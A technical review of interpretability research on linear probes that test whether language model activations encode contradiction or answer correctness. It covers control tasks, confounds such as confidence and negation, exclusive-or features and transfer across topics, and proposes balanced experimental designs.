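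On ContraTales, the team compared the probe, which had an F1 of 0.75, with simpler classifiers. One based on word overlap scored 0.66, one based on new names scored 0.55, and Lookback Lens, which uses the balance of attention between the source and the continuation, scored 0.48. The probe's score is less impressive than its lead suggests, because if half the endings are contradictory, a classifier that flags every ending has an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

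The size of the observer also matters. With the largest one, Gemma-2-27B, the probe scored 0.84 on ContraTales. *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) contains both this figure and 0.75, and the researchers' company post uses 0.84 when comparing the probe with the baselines. The 0.75 matches the score that the paper gives elsewhere for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, but its layer-by-layer results put that model at 0.70 in its best layers. On CNN/Daily Mail, the 9-billion-parameter observer reached 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37.

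After the team trained the 9-billion-parameter observer on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings and refitted the probe, the probe's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Training on coherent stories may have improved the observer's representation of consistency. But if any of those endings were also in the test data, the probe could have scored higher by detecting sentences the observer had been trained on.

Word overlap alone does not explain the news results. When a probe was trained on one news set and tested on the other, its F1 stayed above 0.90, while the word-overlap classifier's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.42. This test covered only the two news sets, so it does not show whether lack of support and contradiction share a direction. O'Neill and colleagues also ran the probe on a million unrelated text sequences. They found no pattern in the highest-scoring sequences, but the lowest-scoring ones consistently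 contained repeated text.

Repetition also appeared when they used the direction for steering. At the start of each news summary, they added a multiple of the unit-length probe direction to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. With a multiplier of +60, GPT-4.1 judged 86% of the 128 summaries to contain hallucinations, and the repetition rate was below 5%. With −60, the hallucination rate was 35% and the repetition rate 84%. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but the lower hallucination rate may be a by-product of the repetition, since a repetitive summary has little room for invented details. The experiment concerned unsupported details in news summaries and did not test whether a direction for contradiction has any effect.

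Jayasekara and colleagues acknowledge that the probe misses some subtle contradictions and handles only those within a single sentence of the continuation. Detecting contradictions that take several steps of inference remains an unsolved problem.

### Truth probes with a premise

Another approach is to probe for truth and check whether the probe's output changes when an earlier sentence contradicts the one being probed. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) did this with two datasets in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. SNLI contains pairs of sentences about pictures, such as the premise that four children are playing in water and the claim that they are wet. EntailmentBank contains school-science facts, which the team combined with right and wrong answers to questions. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that the northern hemisphere has winter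 in December contradict the answer that New York's shortest day is in June.

Each prompt ended with a statement that the second sentence was "correct" or "incorrect". The team recorded the activation at that word and combined the scores for the two versions into a probability that the sentence is true. The label therefore marks whether the second sentence is true, not how it relates to the premise. The team trained some probes on prompts with premises and others on prompts without them.

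The table shows results for logistic regression on EntailmentBank, at the most accurate layer of Llama-2-7B. The last column uses the model's output probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe. The bottom two rows give the average size of the change that an irrelevant premise causes, as a multiple of the change that the real premise causes.

| | Probe trained without premises (layer 16) | Probe trained with premises (layer 18) | Model's own output |
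|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Probability of an entailed sentence | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Probability with no premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a contradicted sentence | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Effect of a premise of random characters | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Effect of an unrelated premise | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Both probes' outputs depend on the context. Even the probe trained without premises gives contradicted sentences a much lower probability than entailed ones. Both probes are also more accurate than the model's own output, which suggests that the activations contain information about truth that the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" does not fully reflect.

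However, irrelevant context also changes the probes' outputs. For the probe trained without premises, a string of random characters changed the probability about as much as a real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect. This sensitivity makes it hard to turn a truth probe into a contradiction probe. A low score could mean that the premise contradicts the sentence or that the sentence was false anyway. To tell which, one would have to compare the scores with and without the premise, but adding meaningless text can change the score by a similar amount.

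Negation caused further errors. On SNLI, the logistic regression trained without premises gave entailed sentences an average probability of 0.67 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.71 when it called the premise incorrect. The second probability should have been lower. Schouten and colleagues link this error to a known flaw in SNLI, where the wording of the second sentence often reveals the label. One of their unsupervised probes reached 63% accuracy on SNLI even though the premise hardly affected its output.

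In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or negated the premise. Schouten and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction-tuned models are more likely to treat earlier statements as true, even those they would otherwise classify as false.

They then shifted the activations of affirmed premises in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B along the truth direction, towards "false". The probability of entailed sentences fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted sentences rose. The difference of means gave a more effective direction for this than logistic regression did. If the shift had merely carried over to later positions, both probabilities should have moved the same way or not at all. The opposite movements suggest that the model combines the premise's position on the truth direction with information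 about how the two sentences relate. However, the team measured both changes along the truth direction, not in the model's output.

Schouten and colleagues propose probes that test whether a model represents a particular relation between two sentences, but leave them to future work.

The wording of the prompt can also change the direction a truth probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by a request to judge whether they are correct. The request changes the geometry of the probes, and a control experiment ruled out the difference in final punctuation as the cause. A contradiction direction fitted on prompts that ask about contradictions may therefore differ from one fitted on ordinary conversation.

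### Conflicts with what the model has memorised

In an earlier study of Llama3-8B, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. Probes at the end of the prompt were no better than chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layers 13 and 14. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, improved until layer 16. Information about which source the model would use therefore appeared slightly later than information about the conflict. This order is consistent with a model that first detects a conflict and then resolves it, but probes alone can't show that the second step depends on the first.

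These probes run before the model replies, so they can at best predict a bad answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated answers, distinguishes such probes from detectors that use activations near the end of the answer.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked a geometric question instead: does a passage change the direction that separates true from false? They gave four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, instructions to either support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false reply from the activation before a true one, at the last position of the prompt. They call the result a truth vector:

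v = h_true − h_false

They then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the passage. In all four models the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and came closer together in the middle ones. The angle was smallest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In later layers it either stabilised or grew again, depending on the model and dataset.

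Passages that opposed the model's stored knowledge rotated the truth vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of the Llama model, opposing passages rotated the vector by 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant text did. In Mistral-Nemo the difference was 12 to 17 degrees. It was much smaller in the other two models, and in Qwen3-4B opposing passages rotated the vector slightly less than two of the five kinds of irrelevant text did.

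This affects any probe with a fixed direction. If a passage rotates the truth vector by an angle θ without changing its length, a probe along the old direction retains only cos θ of the separation between true and false, which is half at 60 degrees. The activations may still separate true from false well along the new direction.

The angle also reflects things other than truth, because the truth vector for a single statement contains everything that differs between the two prompts, including whether the instruction was to support or refute. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent link between the geometric changes and changes in the model's output probabilities, and they describe their analysis as correlational.

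### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The format of answer-correctness studies is suited to detecting contradictions between a question and its answer, because the probe classifies the two together. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They presented each question to Gemma 3 27B twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then used logistic regression to classify the answer as factual or not. They balanced the questions so that "Yes" and "No" were equally likely to be correct.

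The balance makes a success more informative than the score alone suggests. Suppose the activation merely added up information about the question q and information about the answer a:

h(q, a) = f(q) + g(a)

For a linear probe with score s, it would follow that

s(q₁, Yes) + s(q₂, No) = s(q₁, No) + s(q₂, Yes)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the right answers are "Yes" to q₁ and "No" to q₂, the left side adds up the scores of the two right answers and the right side those of the two wrong ones. A perfect probe would make the left side positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. At least one of the four pairs must end up in the wrong class. A probe that separates right from wrong answers cleanly, as this one did on held-out questions, therefore shows that the model has already combined the question and the answer into something more than the sum of the two.

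It is less clear what the model has combined them into. Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of each correct answer. After a few examples, the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. They then added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data to find a direction that stayed the same whichever way the model was supposed to answer.

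Even this direction reversed during longer conversations, including one in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness and another in which it claimed spiritual powers and eventually described itself as a god. The scores for general science questions remained roughly stable, but the scores flipped for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences). Replaying a script that the model had not written had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker one.

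Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a role that the conversation calls for. Their results would also fit a probe direction that represents consistency with the preceding text. When a question appears on its own, a probe may be unable to separate an answer's truth from its consistency with the text so far. But if the model has claimed to be conscious earlier in the conversation, answering "No" when asked whether it is conscious contradicts that claim, whether or not the answer is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. This ambiguity could help or harm a contradiction probe, depending on whether the probe is meant to detect conflict with the question or with the facts.

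Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, used 300 queries about transport, medicine and finance, each with one correct and one incorrect continuation. For example, a query about calling an ambulance in the US came with "911" and with "999", the British number. Logistic regressions at the last token were most accurate at intermediate layers:

| Model | Peak accuracy | Depth of the peak | Accuracy at the final layer |
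|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.85 | 35% | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 47% | 0.75 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.79 | 21% | 0.72 |

The drop towards the final layer is not statistically significant for any single model. Marín planned to compare these results with probe accuracy on neutral queries, where factual knowledge does not decide between the two continuations, but does not report that accuracy. Without this comparison, we cannot rule out that the probes respond to properties of the answer tokens. The paper also does not describe balancing the answers as Lampinen and colleagues did, so that each answer is right for some questions and wrong for others.

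The result at the embedding layer, before any transformer layer has run, also raises doubts about the measurement. The changes in activation caused by the correct and incorrect answers have a cosine of 1.00 there. Two different tokens should not produce this, because the activation at that layer depends only on the token at that position. In many pairs, the recorded position may have held the same token in both versions. A fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, stayed at 0.50 accuracy. Only one of its layers gave a valid probe result, so a measurement problem is at least as plausible as Marín's suggestion that factual processing may require a minimum model size.

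Marín also concludes that models actively suppress the correct answer when they process a wrong one. In the two larger models, after an incorrect token, the logit lens gave the correct token as little as 8% of the probability shared between the correct and incorrect tokens. After a correct token, the lens favoured the correct one. In both cases it favoured the token the model had just processed, which Belrose and colleagues showed it often does in other models. This tendency could explain the result without any active suppression of the correct answer.

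A related probe in *LUMOS* (2026) also classifies one correct and one incorrect answer per question, using the activation at the last token. *LUMOS* evaluates the probe by the average score it gives to correct answers in the test set. This average does not show how well the probe separates correct from incorrect answers, because the probe could also give incorrect answers high scores.

### Choosing an option before choosing a letter

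Multiple-choice questions let researchers separate the answer a model prefers from the letter it has to output. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with 2,365 four-option school-science questions from ARC-Easy. They trained a logistic regression on the activation at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. The paper sometimes describes the label as the option the model selects, which matches the correct option only when the model answers correctly.

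The probe was weak in early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed strong through the final layers. The team then applied it, without retraining, to a much simpler task in which the prompt states an object's colour and asks what colour it is. The option with the highest probe score was always correct from layer 12 of 28 onwards in Llama and from layer 20 of 36 onwards in Qwen, whereas guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

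A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. Its training prompts always labeled the options A, B, C and D in that order, so the position of the chosen option always matched its letter. To separate the two, the team shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, the probe's predictions in the middle layers still matched the chosen option's position, but no longer its letter. Just before the reply, in the late layers, they matched the letter instead. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and later finds its letter.

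If this result also holds for contradiction, a probe at the last position of the prompt may detect that the model is about to output "No", while one at an earlier position may detect the judgment that leads to "No". Shuffling the labels would show whether a probe has found the judgment or the label token.

Decodability did not guarantee use, either. Wong and colleagues ran the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, in which they had exchanged either the letters or the contents of two options. They then copied part of the activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how far this restored the logit of the clean prompt's answer:

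faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupted) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupted)

A faithfulness of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the logit completely. For the second probe, the team copied only the components that the probe uses. Patching them at the line break after the last option had almost no effect, although the winner could be decoded there. Patching them at the opening bracket just before the reply gave a faithfulness above 1.

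The probe for individual options gave a different result. The team copied only the activation's component along the probe direction from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, at the line breaks after the options. When they matched options by letter, so that option A's score went to option A, faithfulness was 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. When they matched options by content, it was close to 0 or negative.

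Wong and colleagues take this to mean that the direction is tied to the letter and may help the model connect an option with its letter. A simpler explanation is that the model uses the correctness of each option, which the direction represents at the line break. Suppose "white" is the correct answer in both prompts but has moved from A to B. Matching options by content should change little, because it copies a high score onto an option that already has one. Matching them by letter gives A a high score and B a low one, so the model favours A.

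### No direct test found

Two searches of arXiv papers from 2025 onwards found no study that trained a probe to detect whether an answer contradicts its question. An older study, or one published elsewhere, may have done so. The most relevant studies depend on what the answer contradicts.

| What the answer contradicts | Nearest evidence | Why it is not a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| A presupposition of the question | Stories such as the one about the haircut in ContraTales (O'Neill and colleagues) | There is no question, and the conflict is with a stated fact |
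| A constraint that the question states | Queries such as the one about calling an ambulance in the US (Marín) | The probe may respond to the answer tokens alone |
| A passage supplied with the question | The colour task (Wong and colleagues) | The correct option repeats a word from the prompt |
| The facts | Balanced yes/no questions (Lampinen and colleagues) | A false answer need not conflict with anything in the question |

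The evidence is strongest for facts, where the balanced questions rule out a probe that relies on the answer word alone. It applies least to presuppositions, because a reply such as "She has never smoked" can be correct and still contradict what its question presupposes. A perfect correctness probe would group that reply with correct answers that fit their questions.

A direct test could extend the balanced design to whole sentences. The answer "She gave up in 2015" fits the question "When did Anna stop smoking?" but contradicts the presupposition of "Why has Anna never smoked?" The answer "She hated the smell and never started" fits the second question but contradicts the presupposition of the first. Each question and answer would then appear once in a consistent pair and once in a contradictory one, so the label could not be predicted from either the question or the answer alone.

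## Control experiments: does the probe read the relation or something correlated with it?

A contradiction probe can be accurate on held-out examples without detecting how an answer relates to its question. It may have memorised which answers go with which label, or it may respond to something that often accompanies a contradiction, such as a hard question, low confidence or the word "not". Researchers have controls for each of these explanations, but they designed most of them for probes of other properties, such as part of speech or whether an answer is correct.

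### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the activations and how much from the probe's own ability to learn. Their method gives the probe a second task with random labels, called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb throughout. No fact about language predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

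selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe is better evidence about ELMo because it is far more selective and almost as accurate on the real task. But it still learned 71% of a meaningless labelling, so making a probe linear does not prevent memorisation.

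Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6%) than probes on the first, but more selective (31.4). The most accurate layer for a contradiction probe may likewise be the one where individual words are easiest to recognise.

Contradiction needs a different control task because its labels apply to pairs of texts rather than individual words. One option is to give each answer a random label and use that label wherever the answer appears. If "Yes", "No" and "Never" recur across hundreds of questions, a probe can learn their random labels and apply them to new questions.

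A second option is to shuffle the real labels among examples that share the suspicious feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5. For contradiction, one would shuffle the labels among examples with the same answer.

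*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the task just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts and found that it reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. It would rank last in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help a probe learn random labels. Activations that identify words clearly make a word-based control task easier for any probe, so selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

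### Hard questions

If a researcher labels which of a model's own answers contradict a reference passage, the contradictory answers will mostly belong to hard questions. A probe could then identify them by detecting how hard the question is.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) measured how well a probe can predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. They recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and fitted a difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. They then tested it on other datasets, including questions about which country a city is in and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate model's text embeddings of the questions, and they asked each model to state its confidence.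 The table gives AUROC for two of their six models.

| | Trivia | Cities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question text | 0.852 | 0.663 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, probe | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question text | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.598 |

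On trivia, the classifier given only the question's text beat the probe for five of the six models. On cities, the probe was better for all six, which suggests that the activations carry information about how likely the model is to answer correctly that the wording alone does not. On GSM8K, no method worked well.

The direction seems to track how familiar a question is. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about famous people's birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored even lower than those they answered wrongly.

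A signal present before the answer cannot reflect a relation between the question and the answer. But attention can carry that signal forward, so a probe fitted after the answer could still rely on it. Fitting a second probe at the end of the question would show how much of the accuracy was available before the answer. A better control is to pair every question with both a consistent and a contradictory answer, as Lampinen and colleagues did with right and wrong answers.

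### An answer, correct or not

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared two ways of computing a direction for correct answers from 50 multiple-choice questions. Writing h(Q, A) for the normalised activation at the last token of question Q followed by answer A, the "standard" displacement compares the right answer with no answer at all, and the "contrastive" one compares it with the average of the wrong answers:

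d_standard = h(Q, right) − h(Q, none)

d_contrastive = h(Q, right) − mean h(Q, wrong)

Subtracting one from the other gives

d_standard = d_contrastive + [mean h(Q, wrong) − h(Q, none)]

The term in brackets is the effect of adding a wrong answer to a bare question. It contains whatever answers have in common, which Armstrong and colleagues call "answer-ness". They averaged each displacement over the 50 questions and used the averages to pick answers to four-option science questions from ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table also shows how often the model gave the right answer the highest probability. The last two rows show the length of the average displacement divided by how much the displacement typically varies between questions.

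| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model's own probabilities | 35.0% | 41.0% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy, standard direction | 26.1% | 35.1% | 27.6% |
| Accuracy, contrastive direction | 44.7% | 61.1% | 66.5% |
| Signal-to-noise, standard | 43.4 | 49.4 | 27.2 |
| Signal-to-noise, contrastive | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

The standard direction was much more consistent across questions than the contrastive one, but much worse at finding the right answer. In Llama and Gemma it was barely better than guessing. A harmful direction would score below 25%, so the paper is wrong to call this one "actively anti-correlated" with choosing correctly. One unexplained exception is layer 12 of the 16-layer Llama model, where the two directions had a cosine of about 0.99 and the standard one reached 58.0%, against 53.2% for the contrastive one.

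Both classes in a contradiction probe's training data should therefore contain an answer, in the same format. A probe trained to separate contradictory answers from bare questions could be almost perfect just by detecting that an answer is present. A consistent direction doesn't rule this out, since the presence of an answer was the more consistent signal.

### Output confidence

Contradictory answers are usually less likely than consistent ones, so a probe might detect an answer's low probability, or the model's uncertainty about what comes next, rather than the contradiction itself. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal such quantities can explain. Its probes predicted the model's loss at each token, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

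The main control variables were the highest probability in the model's output distribution, a measure of confidence, and the length of the activation. Carmichael converted all the variables to ranks, used linear regression to remove the part of the probe's scores and the losses that the controls predicted, and correlated what was left. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.282. Adding the output distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, as a control lowered it to 0.196. Averaged over 13 models, the two main controls removed 57.7% of the raw correlation.

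A stricter test also removed whatever a small neural network could predict from the final layer's activations. The remaining correlation was 0.156 in Mistral 7B but −0.002 in Llama 3.1 8B. On this measure, the Llama probe gave no information about the loss beyond what was already available from the final layer. The small GPT-2 model also passed a shuffled-label check, in which shuffling the labels lowered the correlation after the main controls from 0.292 to 0.014.

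The 57.7% figure doesn't apply to contradiction. A token's loss depends directly on the output probabilities, so a large overlap with confidence is almost guaranteed. A contradiction probe might overlap much less, or more if its examples are badly chosen. To measure the overlap, a researcher could match contradictory and consistent answers on the probability the model gives them, or remove the effect of that probability from the probe's scores, as Carmichael did.

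Beating a confidence baseline doesn't prove that a probe reads the relation itself. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' tests, the contrastive direction distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answers' log-probabilities, but part of the direction's success could still come from likelihood. Controlling for confidence can also remove part of the signal the researcher wants to find, if the model gives an answer a low probability because it has detected a contradiction.

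### Negation and polarity

Negation is common in contradictory texts, so researchers need to balance it across the classes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) does this with 1,250 harmful and harmless statements, in pairs that differ by a negation. About 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the harmless ones contain "not". A rule that calls every statement with "not" harmful would be right just under 53% of the time.

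Balancing the word does not remove every effect of polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something). Marks (2024), in the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, used statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:", but probes transferred less well from affirmative statements to negated ones. Sadiekh and colleagues cite Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024) as finding that truth and polarity lie in distinct subspaces. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) among work on robustness to negation.

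Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses opposites to find a truth direction without labels. It takes a statement and appends "Yes" to one copy (x⁺) and "No" to the other (x⁻). A linear probe followed by a sigmoid function turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1. Training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term penalizes pairs whose two probabilities don't add up to 1, on the assumption that exactly one member of each pair is true. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything, which assumes that the model represents each statement as clearly true or false. Neither term determines which end of the scale means "true", so swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss of a perfect solution at zero.

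The first assumption is doubtful when a presupposition fails. If Anna never smoked, on Strawson's view neither "Anna stopped smoking in 2015" nor "Anna did not stop smoking in 2015" is true.

The polarity-aware version by Sadiekh and colleagues adds the opposite statement, also with "Yes" and "No", and checks whether the four scores fit together. Let x be the harmless statement and y the harmful one. Agreeing with x should go with rejecting y, so p(x⁺) should be close to p(y⁻), and p(x⁻) close to p(y⁺). Their first metric, Polar Consistency, is half the sum of the squared differences within these two pairs. It becomes negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions disagree about which statement is preferable. It is close to 0 when the scores fit, but also when all four are 0.5, so there is a second metric:

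Contradiction Index = p(x⁺)p(y⁺) + p(x⁻)p(y⁻)

The index measures whether a probe's scores for two opposite statements are compatible. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the two "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. With "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 and "No" scores of 0.08 and 0.86, it is 0.20. Despite its name, the index does not detect an answer that contradicts a question, and it does not show which of the two statements the probe scores higher.

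As a control, the team replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between negated pairs and a mixture that included rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The metrics therefore depend on more than the presence of an extra token. The comparison covers only models that reached an accuracy of at least 0.625 in some group of layers, and it cannot distinguish an understanding of negation from a specific response to the word "not".

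### Crossing question polarity with the answer

A balanced design can deal with negation and the answer word together. Take the passage "Anna smokes" and combine two questions with two answers:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anna smoke? | consistent | contradicts the passage |
| Is it false that Anna smokes? | contradicts the passage | consistent |

Let p be 1 for the negatively worded question and 0 for the other, and let a be 1 for "No" and 0 for "Yes". The answer contradicts the passage when exactly one of p and a is 1, so the contradiction label is their exclusive-or, p ⊕ a. When the four combinations of question and answer are equally common, neither the question alone nor the answer alone predicts the label.

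A linear rule on p and a can get at most three of the four cells right. For example, "contradictory if p or a is 1" fails only when both are 1. As with Lampinen and colleagues' yes/no questions, a score that only adds a question term to an answer term misclassifies at least one of the four pairs. This limits accuracy to 75%, even if the probe has memorised every question.

A higher score needs an interaction in the activations. Suppose the average activation in each cell is

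h = h₀ + p·u + a·v + p·a·δ

where u is the effect of the negative wording, v the effect of "No", and δ the extra change when both occur. If δ is zero, the activation only adds the two effects together. If it is not, a linear probe can use it, because

p ⊕ a = p + a − 2pa

Two other measures are stricter than accuracy here. Without an interaction, a linear score on p and a has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although its accuracy can be 75%. The difference of means vanishes as well. The contradictory cells average h₀ + (u + v)/2 and the consistent ones h₀ + (u + v + δ)/2, so

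μ₊ − μ₋ = −δ/2

In this design, the difference of means isolates the interaction, and its length shows how large the interaction is compared with u and v.

### Arbitrary exclusive-ors

If networks produce interactions between unrelated features, finding an interaction is weaker evidence that a probe reads the relation. Rohin Shah suggested that language models often make the exclusive-or of unrelated features linearly decodable for no obvious reason. Marks found this implausible and set out to refute it.

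Marks put "Alice:" before half of the city statements and "Bob:" before the rest, then labeled a statement positive if it began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This combination has no natural meaning, yet linear probes at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified it almost perfectly. In a variation, the inputs ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and probes could also decode the exclusive-or of those words. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

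Linear probes can read the exclusive-or of two features partly because of training. When Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter tensors, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their exclusive-or did no better than the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can reach without a feature combining the two.

Commenters on the post got mixed results. One tested "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on an internal model and got above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the combination, though they stressed that this result was tentative. Another had exceeded 75% in Pythia-70m only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. The effect may depend on the model and the features.

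One reply suggests that the δ in the formula above comes from interference. Attention heads that help to encode both features have to divide their attention between them, so the model encodes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present. Another reply suggests that early layers compute many combinations because the information that determines which ones are needed is not yet available. A third reports simulations of random networks in which exclusive-ors were decodable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

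The interference explanation shows why a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. A probe can be 99% accurate even when δ is tiny, as long as there is little noise in that direction. Contradiction would then be decodable merely because a negative question changes how the model encodes "No".

The same problem affects contrast-consistent search. If every statement has an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, a probe with p(x⁺) equal to the label and p(x⁻) equal to 1 minus the label makes both terms of the loss zero, whatever the label means. A linear probe can do this if the exclusive-or of the label and the "Yes" or "No" answer is decodable, and the loss does not favor truth over other such labels.

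A control for a contradiction probe is to fit a second probe to a meaningless exclusive-or in the same data. For example, half the prompts in each cell could begin with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:", with the second probe fitted to the exclusive-or of the name and the answer. If this probe is as accurate as the contradiction probe, and its difference-of-means vector is as long, the crossed design gives no evidence of anything specific to contradiction.

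A harder version also varies the passage between "Anna smokes" and "Anna does not smoke". Contradiction then depends on three features, and no two of them predict it. According to one reply to Marks, accidental combinations should become rarer as the number of features grows. If so, a contradiction probe that still worked would be harder to dismiss as an accident.

### Transfer to new topics and wordings

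Arbitrary exclusive-ors also give a reason to test probes on new material. Suppose every training example is about smoking. Let c be +1 for a contradictory answer and −1 for a consistent one, and let b be +1 for smoking and −1 for any other topic. Suppose the activations contain c along one axis and the product c·b, the exclusive-or in this notation, along another, scaled by a factor s. During training b is always +1, so the two signals are indistinguishable, and a difference of means uses both. Its score is proportional to

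c + s²·c·b

On a new topic b is −1, and the score becomes c(1 − s²). If the two signals are equally strong (s = 1), the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the product is half as strong as the other signal (s = 0.5), the score still has the right sign and is 60% of its former size. Marks used the first case to argue that probes should rarely transfer, which conflicts with experience. The second case, raised in a reply, may resolve the conflict. In the data on cities, "not" and "Alice" varied along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth.

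Successful transfer therefore suggests that the probe relies mainly on a strong signal that the old and new examples share. The correctness directions transferred unevenly. On high-school biology, Armstrong and colleagues' direction from science questions improved on the model's own probabilities by 20 points for Qwen and Gemma. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it did 11 to 27 points worse in all three small models. It also did not help in choosing among five answers that the model had written freely to trivia questions. It was right 35.3% of the time, against 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever one was available. The team attributes this to the format, since the direction came from short, uniform answers.

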